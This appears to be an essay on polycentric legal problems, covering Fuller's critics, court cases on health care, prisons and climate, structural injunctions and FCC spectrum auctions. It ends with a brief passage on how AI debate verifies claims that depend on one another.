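Small groups of choices can be decided separately with fair safety when the strong interactions stay inside each group. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) called a system "nearly decomposable" if the links between its groups are weak but not negligible.

He illustrated this with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the partitions that divide each room into cubicles are thin. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, though the rooms may still differ a great deal. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. In the short run each room behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it is affected only by their overall temperatures,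 which can be measured with one thermometer per room.

Simon was describing how systems behave, but his idea applies reasonably well to how people should make decisions. A court could decide the choices within each group together, and it would need only a summary of the other groups, such as how much of a shared budget they had used.

The closer a decision is, the weaker its links to other decisions must be for a judge to decide it safely on its own. In the invented example, M's claim to R beats G's by only one point, while 8 points depend on keeping R with C. If the bonus for a pair were half a point, the judge's separate awards would give a higher total than any other division. Weak links can also add up, so 30 other choices that can each shift a decision by a tenth of a point could together reverse a one-point advantage.

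Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature and society, although they make up a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems. One of his examples suggests that the change in aluminum prices Fuller described might not spread far. Simon wrote that the price of a commodity depends significantly on only a few other commodities and on some broad averages, such as the general price level. He made an exception for consumer spending, which has strong links to most industries. If he was right, a court setting prices could perhaps deal with some industries separately, but it would still have to consider aluminum together with the metals and plastics that compete with it.

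He also saw that people might overestimate how common such systems are. People tend to remember complex things as outlines, which have no place for detailed connections between items under different headings, so they may largely miss systems that do not fit this pattern. A list of legal issues is also an outline, so a court could overlook an interaction because its two parts fall under separate issues.

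### Other reasons a question can be hard

A question can involve an enormous number of facts without being polycentric. When officials recount two million ballots, how they read one ballot does not change how they should read the next.

A question can involve many people without being polycentric. If an airline cancels its flights and 50,000 passengers claim refunds, each claim may depend only on that passenger's ticket. The claims interact if the airline cannot pay them all, because a full refund for one passenger then leaves less for the rest.

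Vague words cause a different problem from interacting issues. Suppose a lease forbids the tenant to run a "restaurant" and he parks a food truck outside. Reasonable people may disagree about whether the truck counts, but they can argue about it without settling any other issue.

People also disagree about values. Two friends may agree on every fact about farming and still disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat. They may never agree, but the question stays the same while they argue. But a polycentric problem need not involve any disagreement. A curator who owned all four paintings and had to hang two in each of two rooms would still have to consider which paintings to put together, even if nobody argued with her.

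### A test for polycentricity

A reader can check whether two parts of a question interact in the way that causes trouble:

1. Pick two choices that the question involves, and two possible answers to each.
2. Decide the first choice twice, once for each answer to the second, and see whether the better answer changes.
3. Decide the second choice twice in the same way, once for each answer to the first.

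If neither answer changes, the two choices can safely be made separately. If only one changes, the other should be decided first, as breach is decided before damages. If both change, someone has to compare complete packages, as with R and C.

A thorough check would repeat this for every pair and for every setting of the remaining choices. With ten yes-or-no choices there are 45 pairs, and for each pair the other eight choices can be set in 256 ways, which makes 11,520 checks. In practice people have to start with the pairs that seem most likely to conflict, and they may miss some conflicts.

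By this test, Fuller's railway crossings are not polycentric, because the right answer at one does not depend on the others. But suppose underpasses save lives and the railway can afford only one. Whether it should build at either crossing then depends on whether it is building at the other, and a court that heard the two cases separately might order it to build both.

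## Objections and refinements in legal theory

Few of Fuller's critics deny that the parts of a problem can interact, but they dispute what this means for the courts. Much of the recent argument concerns social rights, such as the rights to housing, health care, food and education. The constitutions of South Africa and many countries in Eastern Europe and Latin America protect these rights. A court that enforces them may soon be telling a government how to spend its money. Wesson, in *Enforcing human rights incrementally*, counts polycentricity among the "far more formidable" objections to giving courts this power.

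### Polycentric problems in everyday cases

The legal scholar Jeff King objected in *The Pervasiveness of Polycentricity* (2008) that almost every case contains some polycentric problems, so courts that stayed away from them would seem to have little left to do. Tax law is a leading example. Suppose a court has to decide whether a consultant can deduct the cost of her home office. If she wins, thousands of other people will claim the same deduction, and the government may have to raise another tax or cut a service. None of those people is in court, yet judges regularly decide tax cases and few people think they should stop.

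Mbazira makes a similar point about civil and political rights, which many lawyers had thought suitable for courts to decide because they seemed to involve only two parties. A ruling on one attorney's right to privacy may set the rule for thousands of other attorneys and their clients. A ruling on one trade union affects other unions and other employers in the same industry.

The fact that these rulings affect people who had no say in them is not enough to make the cases polycentric. If one attorney has a right to keep her files private, so does another in the same position, and neither right depends on the other. The tax example involves some interaction, because the lost revenue has to be offset elsewhere. But one deduction is so small relative to a national budget that it probably won't change the right answer to any other question. Much of this objection therefore succeeds only against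 the looser sense of "polycentric" that Fuller used for the railway crossings.

Divorce is a better example for the critics. Suppose two parents disagree about where the children will live, who keeps the house and whether one should support the other. The parent who has the children has a stronger claim to the house, the parent who keeps the house needs less support, and a parent who has to move far from the school has a weaker claim to the children. These questions depend on each other exactly as Fuller described, yet judges routinely settle them. They can do so because two possible answers to each of the three questions give only eight combinations, and a judge can consider them all.

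J.W.F. Allison, in *Fuller's Analysis of Polycentric Disputes and the Limits of Adjudication* (1994), argued that polycentric disputes are more common than Fuller or his followers recognized, at least when citizens challenge public bodies. He also observed that Fuller's account of adjudication rests on the adversarial hearing, in which the parties supply the evidence and arguments. Judges in France and Germany do more of the investigating themselves, which should help when the parties leave out something important. It would help less with the Timken paintings, because missing facts were not the difficulty there.

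King's *Judging Social Rights* (2012) keeps polycentricity as one of four reasons for judicial restraint, along with democratic legitimacy, expertise and flexibility. Democratic legitimacy concerns who has the right to decide. Nearly everyone pays into the welfare state and benefits from it, so there is a good case for giving everyone an equal voice, which a legislature does better than a court. The argument from expertise is that officials often know more than judges, and the argument from flexibility is that officials need room to change course when a policy goes wrong.

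King concluded that judges should enforce social rights in small steps. A heavily polycentric case would then call for a narrower ruling rather than no ruling. This also suggests why tax cases cause so little worry. Tax judges apply detailed legislation, and if a ruling has bad effects, the legislature can change the law in the next budget. But small steps have the same weakness here as in the correction of precedents, since some improvements require changing several rules at once.

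### Whether critics have misread Fuller

The complaint that Fuller's argument would empty the courts assumes that he wanted them to refuse every case with polycentric elements. Robert Bone disputed this reading in *Lon Fuller's Theory of Adjudication and the False Dichotomy Between Dispute Resolution and Public Law Models of Litigation* (1995). He thought many lawyers drew a false contrast between Fuller, whom they saw as defending an old-fashioned view that courts exist to settle private quarrels, and scholars such as Abram Chayes and Owen Fiss, who defended lawsuits aimed at reforming whole institutions.

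Fuller's words support Bone. Mbazira quotes Fuller as saying that "adjudication should be viewed as a form of social ordering," which means that rulings also guide people who never go to court. Fuller also treated polycentricity as a matter of degree. Mbazira still attributes to him the view that social rights take courts past their proper limits, although the examples in Fuller's essay involve things like paintings, prices and football players.

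The milder reading makes Fuller's claim more plausible but harder to apply. A ban on all polycentric cases would be a bad rule, but judges would know when they had broken it. If the rule excludes only cases that are too polycentric, a judge can invoke it to avoid an unwelcome case and ignore it in the next. Theil complains that lawyers already apply the objection selectively, raising it against environmental and human rights but not against tax or private law.

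### Roach's two-track remedy

According to *A Response to David Landau* (2012), serious scholars and judges had stopped debating whether courts should enforce social rights and were debating how. If polycentricity is a matter of degree, a court might deal firmly with the simpler part of a case and more cautiously with the rest. Kent Roach, a Canadian legal scholar, develops this idea in *Polycentricity and Queue Jumping in Public Law Remedies* (2016).

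If 400 people have waited unlawfully long for hip operations and one of them sues, the court on Roach's first track gives her an individual remedy, perhaps by ordering the health service to operate or to pay for treatment elsewhere. On the second track, the court declares the waiting times unlawful but lets the government work out how to shorten them, since this means rearranging surgeons, beds and budgets. Roach would have the court rely on negotiation between the parties and on the expertise of the legislature and the executive.

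A suspended declaration is one tool for the second track. The court rules that a law is invalid but keeps it in force temporarily so that the legislature can replace it. The Supreme Court of Canada did this in *Chaoulli* (2005), a case about Quebec's ban on private health insurance. For prisons and other complicated cases, Roach proposes a "declaration plus," in which, roughly, the court states what the law requires and then monitors the government's response.

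Roach thinks later writers were wrong to dismiss Fuller's concern for the integrity of adjudication. He believes people who win their cases should get something tangible, and that a court absorbed in running a whole system may overlook them. He sees this danger in a California prison case.

The obvious objection to individual remedies is that they let litigants jump the queue. If there are too few surgeons, an order to operate on the woman who sued delays someone who has waited just as long. Boyle (2020), in *Economic and Social Rights Law*, warns that litigation can shift public resources toward people who can afford to sue. Charities sometimes pay for other people's cases, but they choose which causes to support and may overlook the people in most need. Paying for an operation elsewhere would at least avoid delaying the other patients, though it would still need funding. Roach recommends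 individual remedies only "where possible," and they are probably easiest to justify when they do not use up the scarce resource.

### How judges have used the argument

In January 1995 a ten-year-old English girl, whom the courts called B, suffered a relapse of leukemia. Her doctor thought that she had six to eight weeks to live and that further treatment would not help. Her father found another doctor willing to try more chemotherapy for about £15,000 and, if that worked, a second bone marrow transplant for another £60,000. The chemotherapy had a 10 to 20 percent chance of success and the transplant about the same, so the chance that both would work was perhaps 1 to 4 percent. The local health authority refused to pay.

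In the High Court, John Laws overturned the health authority's refusal. When a child's life was at stake, he said, the authority had to "do more than toll the bell of tight resources" and explain the priorities that had led it to refuse. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision in *Regina v. Cambridge Health Authority Ex parte B* (1995). Sir Thomas Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, said that someone has to make agonizing decisions about how to spend a limited budget to benefit the most patients, but that this "is not a judgment which the court can make."

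Bingham also thought it unrealistic to ask the authority to prove that, if it treated B, some patient C would go without, because no large health authority could organize its finances to show this. Patient C illustrates Fuller's point about proof quite well. If the authority spends £75,000 on B, other patients will probably lose something, but nobody can argue their case because nobody can say who they are.

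Yet a health authority can explain its priorities without finding patient C. It might say that it pays for experimental treatments only above a certain chance of success. A court could then ask whether that rule was lawful and whether the authority had applied it properly to B. Laws accepted that courts should not order spending in ignorance of its effects on other patients. He and Bingham disagreed mainly about how much the authority had to explain.

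The outcome depended on more than the budget. Several of B's doctors believed that the treatment would cause her great suffering for very little chance of benefit, and the Court of Appeal held that it could rule only on whether the refusal was lawful, not on whether it was medically right.

One part of the case did involve two choices that depended on each other, which the judges handled easily. Laws had criticized the authority for considering the full £75,000 when the first stage would cost only £15,000. Bingham replied that the authority could not reasonably begin treatment with only the first stage in mind, since it would have to pay for the transplant if the chemotherapy worked, so it had to decide on both stages together. Deciding on the chemotherapy separately would have been the same kind of mistake as awarding one painting at a time.

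The Constitutional Court of South Africa, in *Soobramoney v Minister of Health (KwaZulu-Natal)* (1997), had better evidence about the other patients. Thiagraj Soobramoney, an unemployed man with incurable kidney failure, needed dialysis two or three times a week to stay alive. The state hospital in Durban had 20 dialysis machines, enough for about 60 patients, and was already treating 85. It gave automatic access to patients whose kidneys could recover, but it generally accepted those with incurable kidney failure only if they were eligible for a transplant. Soobramoney was ineligible because he had heart disease and had suffered a stroke. Only about 30 percent of patients with chronic kidney failure met the guidelines.

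He argued that the hospital could run the machines for longer each day and pay its nurses overtime, since some already worked extra shifts at other hospitals. The court answered that this would cost more and put further strain on machines already showing wear. If he received dialysis, everyone in his position would have to receive it too, at about 60,000 rand a year for each patient treated twice a week. The provincial health department already expected to overspend by 700 million rand. The court dismissed his claim, saying it would be "slow to interfere with rational decisions taken in good faith" by the responsible authorities.

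Lawyers often cite *Soobramoney* as a polycentric case, and rightly, because an hour on a dialysis machine for one patient is an hour lost to another. A specialist at the hospital testified that admitting Soobramoney would put others at risk. The court could still adjudicate because the hospital had already produced a package, its guidelines. The parties could argue about whether the guidelines were reasonable and fairly applied, though nobody suggested that they were unreasonable or unfairly applied. If the hospital had chosen its patients arbitrarily, the court could have objected without drawing up its own treatment schedule.

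Later cases show that courts can accept that budgets are limited and still rule for a patient. In *Ross, R (on the application of) v West Sussex Primary Care Trust*, decided in 2008, the English High Court quoted at length from Bingham's remarks about limited budgets, but ruled for the patient, who had cancer, because the trust's policy on exceptional cases in effect required him to be unique.

South Africa's Constitutional Court has also used the argument selectively. In *Grootboom*, as Mbazira reports, it declined to define the minimum housing that the state owes everyone, partly because some people need land, others need land and a house, and others need money. In *Treatment Action Campaign* (2002), it said that courts are poorly suited to issues where their orders could have many social and economic consequences, but it ordered the government to lift its restrictions on a drug that reduces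 the risk of mothers passing HIV to their babies. The manufacturer had offered the drug free for five years, so the order diverted fewer resources from other patients than dialysis for everyone would have.

### Comparing courts with the alternatives

A court may handle a problem badly but still do better than the alternative. In *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994), the legal scholar Neil Komesar criticized listing one institution's faults and then assigning its work to another without examining the second institution too. He compared courts, markets and political processes by asking who could take part in each and at what cost. Large numbers of people and complicated issues make it harder for courts to work well, but they tend to cause difficulties for markets and political processes too.

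One of Komesar's examples is *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), in which the neighbors of a cement plant sued over its dirt, smoke and vibration. The court let the plant keep operating if its owner paid damages, so the court itself set the price of continuing. If it had ordered the plant to stop, the owner would have had to buy the neighbors' consent to resume, and each neighbor could have held out for more. Komesar saw this choice of remedy as a choice between the market and the court, neither of which was certain to get the price right.

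Theil applies similar reasoning to environmental rights. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 25 percent below their 1990 level by 2020. The state could do this in many ways, from limiting traffic to changing how it produced energy, and the costs and benefits of each depended on the others. Theil replies to Fuller that legislatures and markets also have unintended effects on people who had no part in the decision. He thinks polycentricity may justify some judicial restraint, but not a refusal to hear such cases.

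The Dutch order, which the country's Supreme Court upheld in 2019, poses only a limited challenge to Fuller, because the court fixed a total and left the government to choose the measures, and most of the interaction is among those measures. The Hague Court of Appeal was more cautious in November 2024, when it overturned an order requiring Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030. It accepted that Shell had a duty to limit emissions but found no agreed percentage that it could impose on a single company. It also reasoned that Shell could comply by no longer reselling fuel bought from others, and that other traders would then sell the same fuel. The effect of the order therefore depended on companies that were not in the case, just as the effect of a court-ordered price for aluminum would depend on the makers of steel and plastic.

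Theil's strongest example is *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the US Supreme Court held that states could not segregate their public schools by race. Segregated states had kept many Black citizens from voting, so the claimants had little chance to influence their legislatures. This is a strong reason to prefer the court to the legislatures, but a weaker reason to reject Fuller's account of interaction, because the right answer on segregation did not depend on how a school district drew its bus routes. The polycentric questions came afterward, when someone had to redraw the routes and reassign pupils and teachers.

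Comparing institutions also does not answer Fuller's question. A legislature's failings, however serious, do not give two litigants a fixed issue to argue about. A court may be right to step in because every other body has failed, yet still have to act more like a manager than a judge. Boyle sees courts in roughly this way, as a last resort after ombudsmen, inspectors, complaint systems and elected representatives. The result of the comparison can vary from case to case. In B's case, the alternative to the court was a medically qualified official who had consulted several specialists and knew about the authority's budget. In *Brown*, it was a legislature that part of the population could not vote for.

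### The claim that survives

A version of Fuller's argument can survive these replies, but it is a claim about degree. Several features make a problem less suitable for adjudication, and the more of them it has, and the more strongly, the greater the difficulty:

1. The better answer to each issue changes with the answers to the others, and the interaction is large compared with the advantage that one side would have on that issue alone.
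2. There are too many packages for the parties to compare, or important parts of the problem lie outside the case.
3. No law, guideline or earlier decision gives the judge a standard for testing a package, so the judge has to design one.
4. A mistake would be hard to notice or to reverse.

These features weigh against leaving the decision to a court only if another body would handle it better and give those affected a fair chance to influence the result. High costs count against adjudication only to the extent that spending money on one thing changes what should happen elsewhere.

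The features do not always occur together, so it helps to consider them separately:

| Problem | Interaction | Packages | Standard for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce with three disputed issues | Strong | Few | Broad legal principles |
| Funding for B's treatment | Weak with any one other patient | Very many across the whole budget | No detailed priorities before the court |
| Dialysis in Durban | Strong, because machines are scarce | Very many | Hospital guidelines |
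| Timken paintings | Strong | Very many | Only "equal shares" |

The Timken paintings remain the hardest case for a court, although they raised no major public question. A missing standard is easier to fix than strong interaction among many packages. For example, a court that cannot allocate a health budget can still order the health authority to write guidelines and then hear arguments about whether they are reasonable.

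## How courts and regulators have dealt with polycentric cases

American judges were handling very polycentric problems long before Fuller objected to the practice. Between 1870 and 1933 they reorganized more than 1,000 railroads, according to Abram Chayes's *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976). How much each creditor of a bankrupt railroad can get depends on what the others take and on whether enough equipment is left to keep the trains running. The judges put a receiver in charge of the railroad while the creditors bargained over a plan. Later judges used similar methods in cases about segregated schools, mental hospitals and prisons.

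### Eisenberg, Chayes and Fiss

Melvin Eisenberg replied to Fuller's essay in the same 1978 issue of the *Harvard Law Review*, in *Participation, Responsiveness, and the Consultative Process*. As Eisenberg read Fuller, a judge must listen to the parties, give reasons that respond to what they said, and reach a decision that follows from their proofs and arguments. In what Eisenberg called the consultative process, the decider must still listen, but may also consult other people and reach a result that nobody argued for.

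This abandons Fuller's premise that participation is meaningful only if the decider responds to the parties' reasons. It would have helped with the Timken paintings. A museum that did not know what to prove about the Cézanne could still have described the gaps in its collection, and the decider could have used that information to plan how to divide all the paintings. But the museum could not have known whether its evidence affected the decision.

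Chayes was describing what he thought federal trial judges already did. In the traditional lawsuit, two parties argue about a past event, the loser usually pays, and the court's involvement ends. In what Chayes called public law litigation, the number of parties is large and may change, the evidence concerns what will happen, and the judge supervises the result for years. The parties also negotiate the remedy. A judge typically asks one side to draft an order. That side shows the draft to its opponents because the judge decides anything they can't agree on, and may choose something both dislike.

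Chayes therefore gave up the premise that the parties take part only by presenting proofs and arguments. He had read Fuller's essay in manuscript, and thought negotiation partly answered the worry about courts intruding on a complicated web of relationships. Fuller also objected that this kind of work is "parasitic" because it relies on the respect courts have earned by deciding ordinary cases, and too much of it would use it up. Chayes replied that officials of every kind have always exercised a mixture of powers, and that courts would keep their legitimacy if people came to see the results as just.

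Chayes was less sure about people outside the negotiations. In a school integration case in Norwalk, Connecticut, a court had treated Black and Puerto Rican parents as a single group, but the parents turned out to disagree about a plan that bused only minority pupils. A judge can look for such divisions by sending notices to members of the group or appointing someone to speak for an absent interest. Chayes admitted that hearing from too many people might make a case unworkable, and that courts have little basis for comparing one claim on public money with another.

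Owen Fiss went further in *The Forms of Justice* (1979). He thought adjudication existed to give meaning to public values such as equality, and that settling disputes was incidental. On this view, the judge's duties come first, and people have a right to have their interests represented but not necessarily to take part themselves. Fiss thus rejected Fuller's definition of adjudication. He also denied that polycentricity sets public cases apart, since any judge who lays down a rule affects people and practices far beyond the case.

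If Fiss is right, a court that reorganizes a school system is still adjudicating. But even a judge who understands equality very well has to find bus routes, school boundaries and teaching posts that work together.

### A structural injunction step by step

A structural injunction is a court order that reorganizes an institution, such as a prison system, under years of court supervision. An ordinary injunction usually demands a single act, such as handing over a document, and the court's power over the defendant ends when he complies. The litigation behind the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Plata* (2011) shows how much longer a structural injunction can take.

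Court-ordered reform of an institution begins with a finding that the institution is breaking the law. Prisoners with serious mental illness sued California in 1990. In 1995, after a 39-day trial, a federal judge found that the state was systematically failing to treat them. In a separate lawsuit over physical illness, which began in 2001, the state conceded that its medical care violated the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, so the case moved straight to the remedy.

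The parties then negotiate a plan, which the judge turns into an order. The state agreed to one in the medical case in 2002.

A judge cannot inspect dozens of prisons, so the court appoints either a special master, or monitor, to oversee the plan and report on it, or a receiver to take over the running of the service. The mental health case had a special master from 1995. In the medical case, the judge appointed a receiver in 2005, after finding that a prisoner was dying needlessly every six to seven days.

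The court learns from their reports whether the plan is working. In 2007 the special master reported that mental health care, after years of slow improvement, was getting worse because the prisons were filling up. The state had hired more staff, but the number of patients had grown faster, and bunks now occupied rooms meant for treatment. The receiver reported that wardens and health managers did not have enough staff to obey both court orders, so they had to decide every day which one to disobey.

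The two orders competed for the same doctors, guards and rooms. Each order was reasonable for the case before its judge, just as each award of a single painting was reasonable in the invented museum example. Fixing one shortage at a time didn't work either. More than half of the psychiatrist positions were vacant, but if the state had filled them, the new psychiatrists would have had nowhere to see patients.

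When a plan fails, the court revises it. Both groups of prisoners asked for a limit on the prison population. Under a federal law, the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, only a panel of three judges can order such a limit, and only after milder orders have failed. The prisons held about 156,000 people in buildings designed for just under 80,000. After 14 days of testimony, the panel ordered the state to reduce the population to 137.5 percent of design capacity, or a little under 110,000 people, within two years. The state could choose how to do this, whether by building more space, moving prisoners elsewhere or releasing some early. Individual prisons could stay above the limit if others were far enough below it.

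The panel turned much of a polycentric problem into an argument about one number. It set the ceiling at 137.5 percent, exactly halfway between the 130 percent that the prisoners' experts supported and the 145 percent that a state panel had suggested. Lawyers can argue for a higher or lower ceiling much as they argue over damages. The judges left the hard part, choosing a package of releases, transfers and new buildings, to the state's managers.

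The Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four. In dissent, Antonin Scalia objected that structural injunctions turn judges into "long-term administrators of complex social institutions." The panel had found as a fact that California could reduce its prison population without endangering the public. Scalia thought this was a prediction based on the judges' views about punishment, and that judges with different views would have "found" the opposite. He also complained that the panel had relied on reports by the special master and the receiver, whom nobody had cross-examined. Fuller had the same worry about judges who look for information outside the hearing. Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, answered that the violations had lasted for years, every milder remedy had failed, and the state had offered no evidence for any other number.

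According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *California Systemic Prison Cases*, California responded by changing its parole system and sending many people convicted of less serious crimes to county jails instead of state prisons. Voters reduced the penalties for some offenses in 2014. The panel extended its deadline by more than two years, and the state got below the ceiling in early 2015. Some of the crowding had moved to the jails, which belonged to counties the prisoners had not sued.

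The last step is exit, when the institution obeys the law well enough for the court to withdraw. In 2015 California began to regain control of medical care one prison at a time. The mental health case was still open in 2024, 34 years after it began, when the judge held state officials in contempt for still not hiring enough staff.

### Evidence on whether these orders work

Donald Horowitz made the best-known case against using courts to make social policy in *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977), which traced what happened after four court decisions. He argued that courts are poorly equipped to foresee the consequences of their orders. They see a social problem through one lawsuit, which may not be typical. The rules of evidence are designed to establish what happened between the parties, and are much less useful for predicting how thousands of officials will react to an order. A court learns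 about the effects of its ruling only if someone comes back to complain.

In 1971, a judge ordered Washington, D.C., to spend nearly the same amount per pupil on teachers in every elementary school. The city could comply by moving teachers of special subjects, such as music, between schools, without doing much for the pupils the judge had wanted to help.

Other early critics, whose arguments Charles Sabel and William Simon (2004) summarize in *Destabilization Rights*, thought a court's power was too narrow, because a prison's problems depend on sentencing laws, budgets and institutions outside the case. They also thought it was too shallow, because a court gives orders to senior officials, while the guards on duty decide how prisoners are treated.

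Judges went on issuing the orders anyway. Many lawyers believed that lawsuits of this kind had faded away by the late 1980s, but Margo Schlanger, in *Civil Rights Injunctions Over Time* (2006), showed that orders against jails and prisons continued at a steady rate until Congress restricted them in 1996. In a later article, *The Just Barely Sustainable California Prisoners' Rights Ecosystem*, she gives the proportion of inmates held in places that reported being under a court order:

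| | Early 1980s | 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|
| Jail inmates | 51% | 20% |
| State prisoners | 43% | 22% |

The decline followed a change in the law, so it is only weak evidence that the orders had failed. The earlier figures aren't evidence of success either, since they count orders and don't measure what happened to the inmates.

Evidence about results is harder to find. *The Dynamics of Jail Reform Litigation* points out that single case studies have dominated the research, and a researcher who follows one famous lawsuit can't easily tell what would have happened without it. In California, for example, reviewers classed 66 prisoners' deaths in 2006 as preventable or possibly preventable, then 68 in 2007, 66 in 2008 and 46 in 2009. The fall in 2009 came before the population ceiling took effect. The receiver, who had been in charge for several years, may have contributed to it, but one year's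 figure isn't enough to establish that.

A court order can also achieve its immediate aim but work against the larger goal of the lawyers who sought it. Heather Schoenfeld (2010), in *Mass Incarceration and the Paradox of Prison Conditions Litigation*, writes that the lawyers who brought overcrowding cases in the 1970s and 1980s hoped states would imprison fewer people, and that by 1993 courts had issued orders about prison conditions in 40 states. She found that in Florida the litigation instead encouraged officials to build more prisons. New prisons relieve crowding but also make it easier to imprison more people.

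Courts succeeded most clearly where they could simply forbid a practice. Sabel and Simon credit traditional prohibitions with ending practices such as torture and the leasing of convicts to private employers, and note that detailed commands desegregated many rural school districts in the South. This fits Fuller's argument quite well, because torture is wrong however a prison is run, so a judge can ban it without designing the rest of the prison.

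### Orders that leave the solution to those involved

Sabel and Simon thought that courts had learned from the failures. Early structural injunctions were often long lists of rules, which were difficult to write and even more difficult to change. They argued that by 2004 judges were more often declaring that an institution had failed to meet minimum standards and then making the people involved work out what to do. They said such orders enforce "destabilization rights," meaning rights to unsettle a public institution that keeps failing and that ordinary politics does not correct.

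The ruling is supposed to make agreement possible by unsettling existing arrangements. Before the ruling, officials can protect those arrangements by doing nothing. Afterward they know things will change but not how, and if they fail to agree, the judge may impose something nobody wants. They also find it harder to bargain selfishly when they cannot tell which new arrangement would suit them. In a lawsuit over Alabama's mental hospitals, the state at first resisted the court, but after the judge ruled against it, the two sides agreed on more than 90 percent of the standards.

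The rules they agree on are provisional, and they have to publish or share measurements of how well the rules work. Texas schools, for example, began with a test that rewarded memorizing. Teachers told pupils that area was "about multiplication" and perimeter "about addition." After complaints, teachers and administrators designed a test that required pupils to understand the difference. The new test changed what teachers taught, and that change might later require another change to the test.

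This approach accepts more of Fuller's argument than Chayes or Fiss did. The court decides only whether the institution falls below a minimum standard, a fixed issue that lawyers can argue about. It leaves the interacting parts to negotiation, the method the museums used.

How well this approach works is uncertain, and Sabel and Simon called their own claims inconclusive. In the California medical case, one of their examples, the two sides chose to negotiate without a special master. A year after the article appeared, the judge found that the state had not carried out the agreement and put the receiver in charge. Sabel and Simon also cited research by Jennifer Hochschild suggesting that desegregation in northern cities worked best where judges gave quick, specific orders, and that in Boston, consulting everyone slowed it down.

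The form of the negotiation matters too. In a New York school case, a special master met with each group separately and wrote a plan intended to satisfy them all. Nearly every group attacked the plan, and the court rejected it. Each group had explained what it wanted without having to confront the others' wishes or bargain over them.

### From hearings to auctions for the airwaves

Courts can change their procedures only so far. The US government allocated radio and television channels through hearings for decades before abandoning the hearings altogether.

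Two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other if they are too close together. In 1944 one company applied to open a station in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and another applied to move its station in nearby Muskegon to the same frequency. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, approved the first application and scheduled a hearing on the second. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945) that approving the first application made the hearing on the second pointless, and that the FCC had to consider such conflicting applications together.

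The result was the comparative hearing, in which each applicant tried to prove that it would serve the public better than the others. A 1965 FCC policy statement listed the factors that counted, including whether the owners controlled other media, whether they would run the station themselves and what programs they planned. It gave no formula for weighing the factors against each other, and applicants could arrange their ownership and promises to suit the list. In 1993 a federal appeals court struck down the preference for owners who ran their own stations, because the FCC could not show that the preference produced better broadcasting.

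Hearings were also slow, and when mobile telephones arrived in the 1980s, the FCC had hundreds of local licenses to award. It held hearings for the largest cities and then, with permission from Congress, switched to lotteries. Fuller had said that a hearing would be a farce if the judge then decided by throwing dice. The lotteries avoided that problem because they replaced the hearings. But they attracted nearly 400,000 applications, many from people who had no intention of running a telephone company. In 1989, for example, a group of dentists won the license for Cape Cod and soon sold it to a telephone company for $41 million.

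A lottery also assigns licenses without regard to the connections between them. A license for one region is worth more to a company that already holds the license for the region next door, because its customers can travel between the two. Telephone companies spent years buying scattered licenses to assemble networks. The economist Ronald Coase had argued in 1959 that the government should sell the right to use frequencies, and Congress allowed auctions in 1993.

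The first auction, in July 1994, raised $617 million for ten nationwide licenses. It offered all of them at once, and bidding stayed open on every license until nobody wanted to raise a bid on any of them. A company that found one license too expensive could switch to another. This partly solved the ordering problem with the four paintings, where the judge's sequence determined who got the better pair. But a company that needed two licenses together could still end up paying for one and losing the other.

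### The incentive auction of 2016–17

By the 2010s, mobile companies wanted frequencies that television stations were using. The FCC decided to pay some stations to give up their channels, move the remaining stations into a smaller range of channels, and sell the frequencies this freed. Almost every part of the plan depended on the others. Whether a station in Philadelphia could move to a given channel depended on the channels of stations in New York and Baltimore, which depended on those of their own neighbors. The calculation covered nearly 3,000 stations in the United States and Canada and more than 2.5 million constraints, each ruling out a pair of channel assignments that would cause interference.

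In an invented example of the auction, three stations all interfere with each other and only two channels will remain, so one station has to leave the air. Station A would accept $3 million to close, B would want $5 million and C would want $8 million. The auctioneer offers each of them $10 million and then lowers the offer in steps. Just below $8 million, C decides to keep broadcasting. Software checks that A and B could each, on its own, still share the remaining channels with C, so the offer to them keeps falling. Just below $5 million, B decides to stay too. B and C now fill both channels, so A's price stops falling and it receives about $5 million to close.

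Each station only had to decide, at each price, whether it would rather have the money or the channel, so nobody had to prove which station ought to close. The real auction offered different stations different prices, but it used the same check before lowering any of them. If the software ran out of time before finding a channel arrangement that included the station, the FCC treated the station as one that would not fit. A timeout could therefore cost the government money, but it would not leave a station without a usable channel.

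The auction also determined how much spectrum to clear. The FCC first tried to free 126 megahertz, for which the stations wanted about $86 billion and the mobile companies offered about $23 billion. It reduced the target three times, until the buyers' bids covered the cost at 84 megahertz. Neil Newman, Alexandre Fréchette and Kevin Leyton-Brown, who helped build the software, report the result in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*. The sale raised $19.8 billion. Of that, $10.05 billion went to 175 stations, and more than $7 billion went to the Treasury after other costs. Nearly 1,000 other stations moved to new channels.

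A comparative hearing could have handled two or three rivals for one channel, but not thousands of stations arguing over complete national plans. A station's lawyer would not have known which channel to argue for until everyone else's position was settled. The auction used both of Fuller's alternatives to adjudication. The stations and mobile companies bargained over money, and the FCC used software to arrange the channels as a manager would.

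Software could do this because engineers can calculate interference in advance from factors such as distance, power and terrain. Finding a plan may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished one by going through the constraints one at a time. California's prison officials had no comparable list of acceptable combinations of staffing, crowding and treatment.

The auction also left out some of the interests that the hearings were meant to consider. A station's price reflected what its owner would lose by closing. Viewers who would miss its local news could not bid, whereas at a comparative hearing someone could have argued on their behalf.

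## What debate theory proves about claims that depend on one another

A channel plan for thousands of television stations is hard to find but easy to attack, because one pair of interfering stations ruins it. AI debate makes use of this difference. If Alice presents a plan, Bob can name two stations that interfere, and the judge checks only that pair instead of reading all 2.5 million constraints. If Bob can't find such a pair, that is some evidence that the plan works.

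Computer scientists have studied how far this method extends. Their results help with Fuller's argument because they separate two properties that are easy to confuse: how much the right answer to one part of a question depends on the other parts, and how easily a few mistakes can overturn a conclusion.

### Why a huge argument can have a short debate

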